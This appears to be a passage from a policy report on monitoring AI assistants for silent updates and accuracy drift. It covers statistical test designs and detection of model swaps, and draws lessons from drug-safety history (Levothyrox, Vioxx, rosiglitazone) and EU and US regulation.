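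Bennett and colleagues found that the incidence of pure red cell aplasia did not peak until 2001. Investigators could compare brands, countries and years because they knew which product patients had received and when it had changed. Patients had received Eprex under the skin in countries with many cases and into a vein in countries with none. Storing the drug better and injecting it into a vein cut the incidence by 83 percent. The cause was harder to establish. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* describes two theories: that the new formula was unstable and clumped together, or that chemicals leached from the rubber stoppers in the syringes.

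In the second case, France's medicines regulator, ANSM, asked Merck to make the dose in its thyroid drug Levothyrox more stable during storage (ANSM, 2017). Merck kept the active ingredient but replaced lactose with mannitol and citric acid. The new tablets went on sale on 27 March 2017.

In August, patients began to report side effects in large numbers. By mid-April 2018 there were 31,411 reports, equivalent to 1.4 percent of about 2.2 million users, according to ANSM's *Enquête officielle (3 ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018). The symptoms were of the same kinds as those reported with the old formula, but far more frequent than expected. Patients with normal hormone levels described the same problems as those whose levels were too high or too low. The investigators concluded that, even in these numbers, the reports could no longer help explain what was happening.

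ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019) then used health records to compare 1,037,553 people who started the new formula in spring 2017 with the same number of similar people who had taken the old one a year earlier. It found no increase in deaths, hospital stays or long sick leave linked to the new formula. Medical consultations rose by 2 percent, mostly between August and October, whichever month the patients had switched. This timing suggests that publicity played a large part, because an effect of the tablets should follow each patient's switch. But patients most often dated their first symptoms to June and July, soon after most of them had switched. Some probably did have trouble adjusting, although many gave those dates after the story was in the news.

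France could make this comparison because everyone knew the date of the change. In Israel, the formula of another thyroid drug changed in February 2011 without doctors knowing. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* explains that they saw patients with hormone problems but did not connect the problems with the new tablets. Like those doctors, people who test AI assistants usually don't know when the product has changed.

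### What changes in an AI assistant, and who discloses it

An assistant has several parts that a developer can change without renaming the product.

| Part | What it does | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hold the numbers the model learned in training | Different errors and wording |
| System prompt | Gives the model hidden instructions before the user's question | Shorter answers or fewer links |
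| Retrieval | Finds pages and selects extracts from them | Different sources |
| Routing | Sends each question to one of several models | A cheaper model answers some questions |
| Filters | Block or restrict some content | Refusals where there used to be answers |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the developer does not disclose. The paper scores nine developers on 29 questions about disclosure. The average score was 44.4 percent of the maximum; OpenAI scored 23 points out of 37 and Meta scored 8. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behave.

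None of the seven developers with a comparable chat product disclosed which dated version it was running. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety evaluation. One person scored the developers and a co-author checked the evidence, so small differences between developers may not mean much. The finding that no developer offered a way to confirm the model is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

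A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over 19 months. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, instead gives each version a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the code can later confirm that the version is identical, much as a batch number identifies a biological drug.

Developers also decide when to retire a model. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) read the public documents of five developers and a hosting company. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the notice periods for retiring models ranged from none to six months. In the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six in their policies. French patients have had more time with the old Levothyrox formula, sold as Euthyrox, which will remain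 available until the end of 2028, according to *Lévothyrox : l’ancienne formulation disponible jusqu’en 2028 !* (Coucke-Haddad, 2025).

### How far do the answers move?

The best-known early study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June.

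The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test did not show that it had lost an ability. Users still got different answers, which is what independent monitoring measures. But testers should balance their questions, for example by including true stories as well as false ones, because otherwise a change in a model's usual answer can look like a large drop in accuracy.

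More recent evidence suggests that products often change slowly and sometimes abruptly. In Vasilyev's month-long test of judgments about presidential decisions, answers 25 days apart differed only slightly more than answers one day apart. For four of the five chatbot configurations, the average difference grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

The fifth was Mistral's chatbot, which changed abruptly on 27 September 2026 when the company moved the account to a new system. Its average confidence dropped from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, its comments on the decisions nearly tripled in length, and its scores became milder. These changes lasted for the rest of the month. The main visible sign that day was a renamed option in the interface.

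Two other changes were temporary. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14.3 percent of the decisions a score of zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before the release. It returned to normal on release day. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, wrote longer comments and reported a later training data cutoff on six days. The study can't show whether accuracy changed, but someone who tested Opus 5 on one random day that month would have had a one in six chance of measuring the unusual version. Spreading each round of questions over several weeks would better represent what users received.

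Facchini covered a longer period, sending identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The prompts asked the model to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and its preference for French names disappeared. Neither change was conclusive under the strictest test, but together the nine measured effects differed more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). Facchini's 2025 records don't show which model answered, so the cause is unknown.

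The other three models from 2025 were no longer available by the same route, but the preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, including those of the replacement models. The general finding therefore held longer than the exact numbers did. Similarly, some of an assistant's links may still fail to support its claims after several updates, even if the rate is no longer 11 percent.

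A new release is a good reason to test again. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of four families of downloadable models. Scores on truthfulness, fairness and safety changed by an average of 8 points between releases, compared with about 2 points expected from chance. Nearly half of the changes were declines. The models were much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, whose scores may change by a different amount.

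### How much work is a wave of testing?

Suppose that testers want to know whether an assistant's error rate has risen from 10 to 15 percent between two rounds, or waves. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. If each wave uses different questions, the number needed per wave is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

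With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent would take about 3,800.

Asking each of five assistants 680 questions a month would produce 40,800 answers a year. If marking each answer by hand took five minutes, the total would be 3,400 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. An AI judge would reduce the work, but people would still have to check the judge's accuracy whenever a product changed.

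Slow marking also makes results out of date. The EBU's broadcasters collected answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October. OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's main model in August, so the figures for ChatGPT described a product that most users no longer had. A smaller test published within two weeks would often be more useful to readers than a larger one published after four months.

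### Asking the same questions every time

Testers can reduce the number of questions by using a fixed panel, which is a set of questions that they repeat in every wave. This allows the paired comparison that Miller recommends. If *b* and *c* are the shares of answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the number of questions needed is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

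Some answers will switch between right and wrong even if the product has not changed. In Wang and colleagues' tests of chat products, about 5 percent did so between repeats. If these switches are split equally between the two directions and the error rate then rises by 5 points, 7.5 percent of answers go from right to wrong (*b*) and 2.5 percent go from wrong to right (*c*). The panel then needs about 310 questions if the same ones are asked in both rounds, instead of 680 if they are not. Oumi's before-and-after comparison used the same questions both times, but the BBC's did not.

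A panel shows change well but covers only its own questions, so testers also need fresh ones to estimate the overall error rate. They must recheck the answer key before each wave, because a new pope or a new election deadline can make an old answer wrong. If testers replace the judge, they should have the new one re-mark saved answers from earlier waves.

A control would help separate these causes. Testers could download an open model, keep it unchanged on their own computer and ask it the panel questions without web search. If its score changed by more than chance would explain, the cause would have to be the questions or the marking.

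### Checking every month without raising false alarms

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each monthly comparison with a known baseline has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Vaccine researchers have the same problem because they want to check new health records every week and stop as soon as they see a danger.

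Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) for this purpose. At each check, analysts compare the total number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected, *μ*. If *c* is larger, they calculate:

LLR = *c* × ln(*c* / *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the normal rate does. The analysts set the alarm threshold in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, rather than at each check, is 5 percent.

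Suppose that testers ask an assistant 100 new questions a month for a year and its normal error rate is 10 percent. They expect 120 errors in total, which gives an LLR threshold of about 4. After four months they expect 40 errors. If they have found 60, the LLR is 60 × ln(1.5) − 20, or about 4.3, and they raise the alarm. A single test planned for that month would have required only about 52 errors. The requirement is stricter here because the testers can check every month.

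If the error rate had risen to 15 percent at the start, the total would typically cross the threshold after about four months. A rise after ten normal months would take about eight months to detect, because the earlier good results dilute the later bad ones. Testers should restart the count whenever they learn that the product has changed. They also need a large first wave of tests to establish the normal error rate. Each month's questions need to be new, because repeating a question the assistant keeps failing would count the same error more than once.

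### Has the developer swapped the model?

Testers can look for a change without marking any answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of outputs from the same prompts. Their method scores how similar the texts are within each set and between the sets:

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

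If the same model produced both sets of outputs, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To see how large that difference could get by chance, testers repeatedly shuffle the outputs between the two sets and recalculate it. With an average of ten outputs per prompt, the method typically detected about 77 percent of the alterations that the researchers tried. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs that did not match those from the original weights.

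Gao, Liang and Guestrin could run the original Llama models themselves. Outsiders have no reference copy of ChatGPT, but they can compare this week's answers with last week's, using prompts that don't call for a web search, since the web changes every day. Abraham and Bucknall cite newer methods, from 2025 and 2026, for detecting silent updates efficiently.

A positive swap test shows that something has changed, but not whether the answers got worse, since a harmless edit to the system prompt could trigger it. A negative result doesn't rule out a change, because the prompts may miss it. When Opus 5 became more neutral, for example, the length of its comments and the training cutoff given in its answers stayed the same. A swap test is therefore best for deciding whether to run the next full wave early.

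### Should testers follow abilities instead of products?

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals monitor capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarising or translating, instead of each task separately. Older medical software did one task, such as predicting sepsis, and was likely to get worse as patients came to differ from those in its training data. A general language model was not trained for one task or group of patients, so hospitals can't assume that it will decline in this way.

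Their example is a hospital that uses a model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the cases from all three tasks, they find that the omissions happen when the input is too long.

Outside testers could use the same idea. Suppose they ask 200 questions each about health, voting and news, and the number of answers that misread a source rises from 8 to 16 in every subject. Chance could plausibly explain any one of these increases. Across all 600 questions, the number rises from 24 to 48, and chance would produce an increase that large less than 1 percent of the time. Testers should label each error by type as well as by subject so they can add up the same kind of error across subjects.

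Combining subjects can also hide a problem that affects only one of them, such as outdated voting rules. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own checks. They also acknowledge that hospitals may not know when a supplier has updated a model. That is a reason to keep testing even if decline is not inevitable.

A continuous series of monthly error rates for ChatGPT can still be useful if no model lasts a year, because it describes the service people use every week, whichever model OpenAI is running. The series can't show what a particular model would do today, so a buyer who needs to know that has to test the current version. Testers should mark every known or suspected change to the product on the published chart, so that readers can see whether the error rate changed at the same time.

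## What can outsiders not learn without the developer's data?

Monthly tests can show that an assistant is getting more voting questions wrong, but only the developer knows how many voters asked it such questions. Drug researchers have often lacked the manufacturer's records too. The histories of rofecoxib, a painkiller, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, show what researchers learned without those records and how long it took.

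### Rofecoxib and other people's records

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the company withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

VIGOR, a trial in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, provided an early warning. About 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA received the results in June 2000. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible.

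By the end of 2000, Merck's trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Researchers who pooled those trials four years later found that patients taking rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of those taking a placebo or another painkiller.

A placebo-controlled trial finally ended the argument. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues designed it to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, and reported the heart risks in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. Patients on rofecoxib had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 3,059 patient-years (1.50 per 100), while those on placebo had 26 in 3,327 (0.78 per 100). The risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.

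*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) also linked rofecoxib to serious heart disease, using data from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian insurer and hospital operator. The researchers found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, and matched each case with four similar people. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with its rival celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high at large doses. Naproxen did not protect against heart disease, which undermined Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

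In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) worked out when health records and spontaneous reports could each have revealed the heart attack risk of rofecoxib. In European health records covering 30 million people, the heart attack rate among rofecoxib users was 4.5 times the expected rate by the third quarter of 2000. In VigiBase, the WHO's database of reports, the signal appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports, 93 percent happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only afterwards.

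That comparison probably makes the health records look better than they were. The method did not correct for differences between rofecoxib users and other patients, and researchers would have waited six months to a year for the data. Patadia and colleagues also searched VigiBase for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms, but not for plain "myocardial infarction". *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks made up a large share of rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. But reports about celecoxib showed a similar pattern, so a regulator could not have learned from these reports which drug was more dangerous, as it could from Kaiser's records.

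Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise with British general practice records. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This method could have detected the risk two years after launch. Over the whole period, it showed an 83 percent increase in risk, whereas a comparison between patients showed an 18 percent increase. The 83 percent figure may be too high, because rofecoxib use grew each year, which made patients more likely to be taking it in later periods.

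### Rosiglitazone and a legal settlement

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the manufacturer of rosiglitazone, had the relevant trials in its files. New York's attorney general had sued the company over unpublished results for a different drug, an antidepressant. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the 2004 settlement required GSK to post its trial results on a public website.

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used that website for their 2007 paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*. Of the 42 trials they included, 35 came from the company's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Without the settlement, they would have lacked those 26 trials, more than half of the total.

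Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial and then combined the results. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 3 to 98 percent. Simply adding up the patients from all the trials is misleading, because some short trials with few heart attacks had put far more patients on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatment. Those totals make the drug look slightly safer, with heart attacks in 86 of the 15,565 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55 percent) and 72 of the 12,282 in the comparison groups (0.59 percent).

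MDedge reported GSK's reply that the conclusions rested on "incomplete evidence". The company's own analysis, which it gave the FDA in 2006, had found 31 percent more events caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that when trials record so few events, the result can depend heavily on the statistical method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase was no longer statistically significant with some alternative corrections, although every analysis leaned towards higher risk.

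In July 2007 FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and the agency added its most prominent kind of warning that year. A later trial of 4,447 patients, RECORD, did not settle the question. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the trial's estimate as 14 percent more heart attacks, with an interval from 20 percent fewer to 63 percent more. In 2010 European regulators took the drug off the market and the FDA restricted it. Independent experts then rechecked the RECORD data at the FDA's request and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

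Researchers still disagree about whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. The public register let outsiders raise the question and others check their answer, but too few heart attacks occurred in the trials to settle it.

### Sentinel and the green forms

After rofecoxib, American regulators wanted data that did not depend on manufacturers or on doctors' willingness to report. The FDA launched Sentinel in 2008, and by 2016 its databases held records on 178 million people. Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers. The FDA sends each organisation a program to run and gets back mainly summary counts.

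The blood thinner dabigatran shows why it helps to know how much a drug is used. The FDA received a surge of reports of serious bleeding after dabigatran went on sale in 2010. A pilot version of Sentinel found 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin. But a 2014 study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for differences between the two groups, found 28 percent more of these bleeds with dabigatran, though fewer bleeds in the brain. Researchers need to compare similar patients even when they know how much each drug is used.

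Britain began using a cheaper method, prescription-event monitoring, in the early 1980s. The office that paid pharmacists sent details of prescriptions for new drugs to the Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton. Some months later, the unit sent each patient's doctor a form asking about everything that had happened to the patient since, whether or not the doctor suspected the drug. Many doctors never returned the form, but the unit knew how many patients it had asked about. Its study of about 15,000 people on rofecoxib found more strokes and related events than among users of a rival painkiller, but too few heart attacks to draw a firm conclusion about them.

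Insurers hold records of patients' prescriptions, but no outside body holds a comparable record of everyone's conversations with ChatGPT. The nearest equivalent is an employer or university that buys an assistant for its staff and can export their conversations. Ten universities could run the same checking software on their own logs and publish only the totals, much as Sentinel's partners do. This would cover only paid accounts and educated users, and the universities would need their staff's consent. As with the green form, a tester could also recruit ordinary users and ask them a month later what they did with the answers they received.

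### What developers know and what outsiders can use instead

Each substitute for the developer's data leaves out certain people or certain questions.

| Developer's data | Outsiders' substitute | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask | Donated conversations and public chat logs | Donors remove private topics; public logs attract enthusiasts |
| How many people saw each version | Browsing panels | Panels often miss phone apps and can't identify the model |
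| Complaints, including thumbs-down ratings | Public posts and incident databases | Conspicuous failures crowd out subtle ones |
| Error rates on real conversations | Tests with the outsiders' own questions | The questions may be harder or easier than real ones |

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers and outside economists used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. About 29 percent of the messages were requests for practical guidance, 24 percent for information and 24 percent for help with writing. Testers can use these shares to weight their test questions, but they still need the wording of real questions, which the study did not release.

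Outsiders can see how real users word their requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT through a website for AI developers, and in return users agreed to let them publish the chats. The website's users were probably more technical than most people. Some may also have chosen it because it didn't require an account, which would make unusual requests more common.

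Donated conversations come from a wider range of people, since anyone can download their ChatGPT history and pass it on. But donors can delete what embarrasses them. Suppose health questions make up 20 percent of all questions, and an assistant's error rate is 20 percent on health questions and 8 percent on others. Its overall error rate is then 10.4 percent. If donors remove half of their health questions, those questions fall to 11 percent of the sample and the estimated error rate falls to 9.3 percent. A larger sample would have the same bias.

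Browsing panels can measure exposure without the developer's help. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting adults. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. At the 9 percent error rate from Oumi's test, that share would mean about nine million wrong answers an hour, compared with seven million using Xu and colleagues' share. Pew also found that people clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of the visits where a summary appeared, so few readers would notice that a citation didn't support the text.

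### Error rates that OpenAI has published

OpenAI has also measured accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't do. In these tests, reported in its GPT-5 system card, a safety document from August 2025, the models could search the web. An AI judge, also with web access, split their answers into claims and checked them.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major factual error |
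|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 main, its replacement | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3, an older reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking, its replacement | 4.5% | 4.8% |

People who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with 75 percent of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find real errors that the people had missed. That may be right, but outsiders can't verify it because the company did not publish the conversations. The system card also does not report whether the links supported the claims.

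OpenAI's later figures can't extend this series. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.4's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers 18 percent less likely to contain an error. Unlike the earlier figures, these came from prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. If most of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.2, the prompts were ones that were hard for GPT-5.2, which would make GPT-5.4 look better by comparison. The announcement also gave relative improvements rather than error rates, so readers can't tell whether the share of false claims fell from, say, 30 to 20 percent or from 3 to 2 percent.

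A useful series of accuracy measurements would apply the same method to a new random sample of conversations every quarter, and an outside team would re-mark some of the answers. Developers could do this without releasing the conversations by letting the team work on company computers. This still would not be independent monitoring, because the developer could end the arrangement after a quarter with poor results.

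### What European law will open up

Access would be harder for a developer to withdraw if outsiders had a legal right to it. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The category is for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

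OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that this may be demanding for a product that changes so often. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for a yearly audit. The audit could examine data that outsiders never see, but it would not be independent in the sense used here, because companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

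Researchers can request internal data themselves. Suppose a university team wants to know how often ChatGPT answers health questions without searching the web. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. The team applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in its own country or to Ireland's, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. It must be free of commercial interests, disclose its funding, protect the data and promise to publish its results free of charge.
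2. The Irish regulator normally decides within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a formal request for the data.
3. OpenAI can ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist. Commercial concerns alone do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may lead to tighter security.
4. The team receives the data or analyses it on a secure system. OpenAI should also supply documentation such as logs of changes, which would help the team to work out which version gave each answer.

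Eighty working days is almost four months, long enough for OpenAI to replace the model the team wanted to study. The early record is also discouraging. PPC Land (2026) reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes a 20-month wait before the access rules took effect. AlgorithmWatch then asked for data on whether people who see AI Overviews still visit the source websites. Its request did not cover accuracy, although it had found overviews that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he left office.

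The law also gives researchers outside universities, including those at nonprofits, access to whatever is public on a service. This matters less for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most conversations with it are private.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. It fined Temu, another shopping site, €200 million two years after designating it, and the law sets no deadline for finishing a case.

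### Is an everyday mistake a systemic risk?

Inaccuracy is not on the DSA's list of systemic risks. The list includes illegal content and harm to elections, public security, public health, children and fundamental rights, among them freedom of information and consumer protection. A pattern of wrong voting deadlines would fit under elections, and dangerous medical advice would fit under public health, but a wrong opening date for a museum does not fit any of the categories.

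The case for including citations in OpenAI's assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is stronger than the case for including isolated errors. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine connect the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources with the law's concern about algorithms that amplify some information over the rest. They also argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers, because the law protects media pluralism. Italy's media regulator made a similar case about Google in April 2026, when it asked the European Commission to examine AI Overviews after newspaper publishers complained, according to Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

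These arguments concern where readers go and which publishers they see. A researcher seeking data on citation support would do best to tie the request to a listed risk, such as health advice that the linked sources don't support. A request for the general error rate might fail, although a monitoring programme needs that rate most.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls the chatbot a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled this. If it decides that the chat function does not count, answers without links, which readers find hardest to check, might receive the least scrutiny.

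### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Outsiders who rely on their own tests may break the developer's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied restrict benchmarking (comparative testing) or competitive use in ways that could discourage such tests. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a company could stretch to cover a test. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to its models, and according to news reports, benchmarking was among its concerns. A university that publishes error rates isn't a competitor in the same sense, but it could still lose its accounts halfway through a series of tests.

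Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators.

Two of these conditions need careful wording. If testers had to give notice before a test, the developer could treat their accounts differently. Requiring notice only after they have collected the answers would avoid this. A strict ban on commercial aims would exclude Oumi and perhaps newspapers, so a duty to disclose interests would be better.

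### Who can order a change?

A drug regulator can act on what it learns. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a manufacturer to change a drug's warnings, and it can also withdraw approval. Few AI laws give anyone comparable power when an AI assistant gives a wrong answer.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to monitor them after sale and meet standards of accuracy. General-purpose assistants are not normally in that category, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. These include death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The case of the man who ate bromide might qualify if investigators could link his illness to ChatGPT's answer, but harmless errors such as wrong dates would not,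 however many there were.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but, like SB 53, focuses on disasters.

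| Law | What it covers | Does it reach ordinary factual errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks of very large services | Possibly, if a pattern of errors threatens elections, health or another listed interest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring and accuracy in listed uses | Only where a company supplies an assistant for such a use |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents | Only if an error contributes to serious harm |
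| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe safety incidents | No |

Older laws sometimes cover more. European data protection law, for example, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint under it on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. Such complaints are possible only when the error concerns an identifiable person.

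Suppose a tester finds next spring that ChatGPT gives the wrong voter registration deadline in one answer out of ten. If the election is in an EU country, the tester can send the evidence to the Commission, which can ask how OpenAI assessed the risk and eventually fine the company. If the election is in California or New York, neither state's AI law would require OpenAI to report or correct the error, and the tester would have to rely on publicity. Nissen and Wolski had no power over GSK either, but the FDA did, and it added a warning to rosiglitazone's label within six months of their paper.
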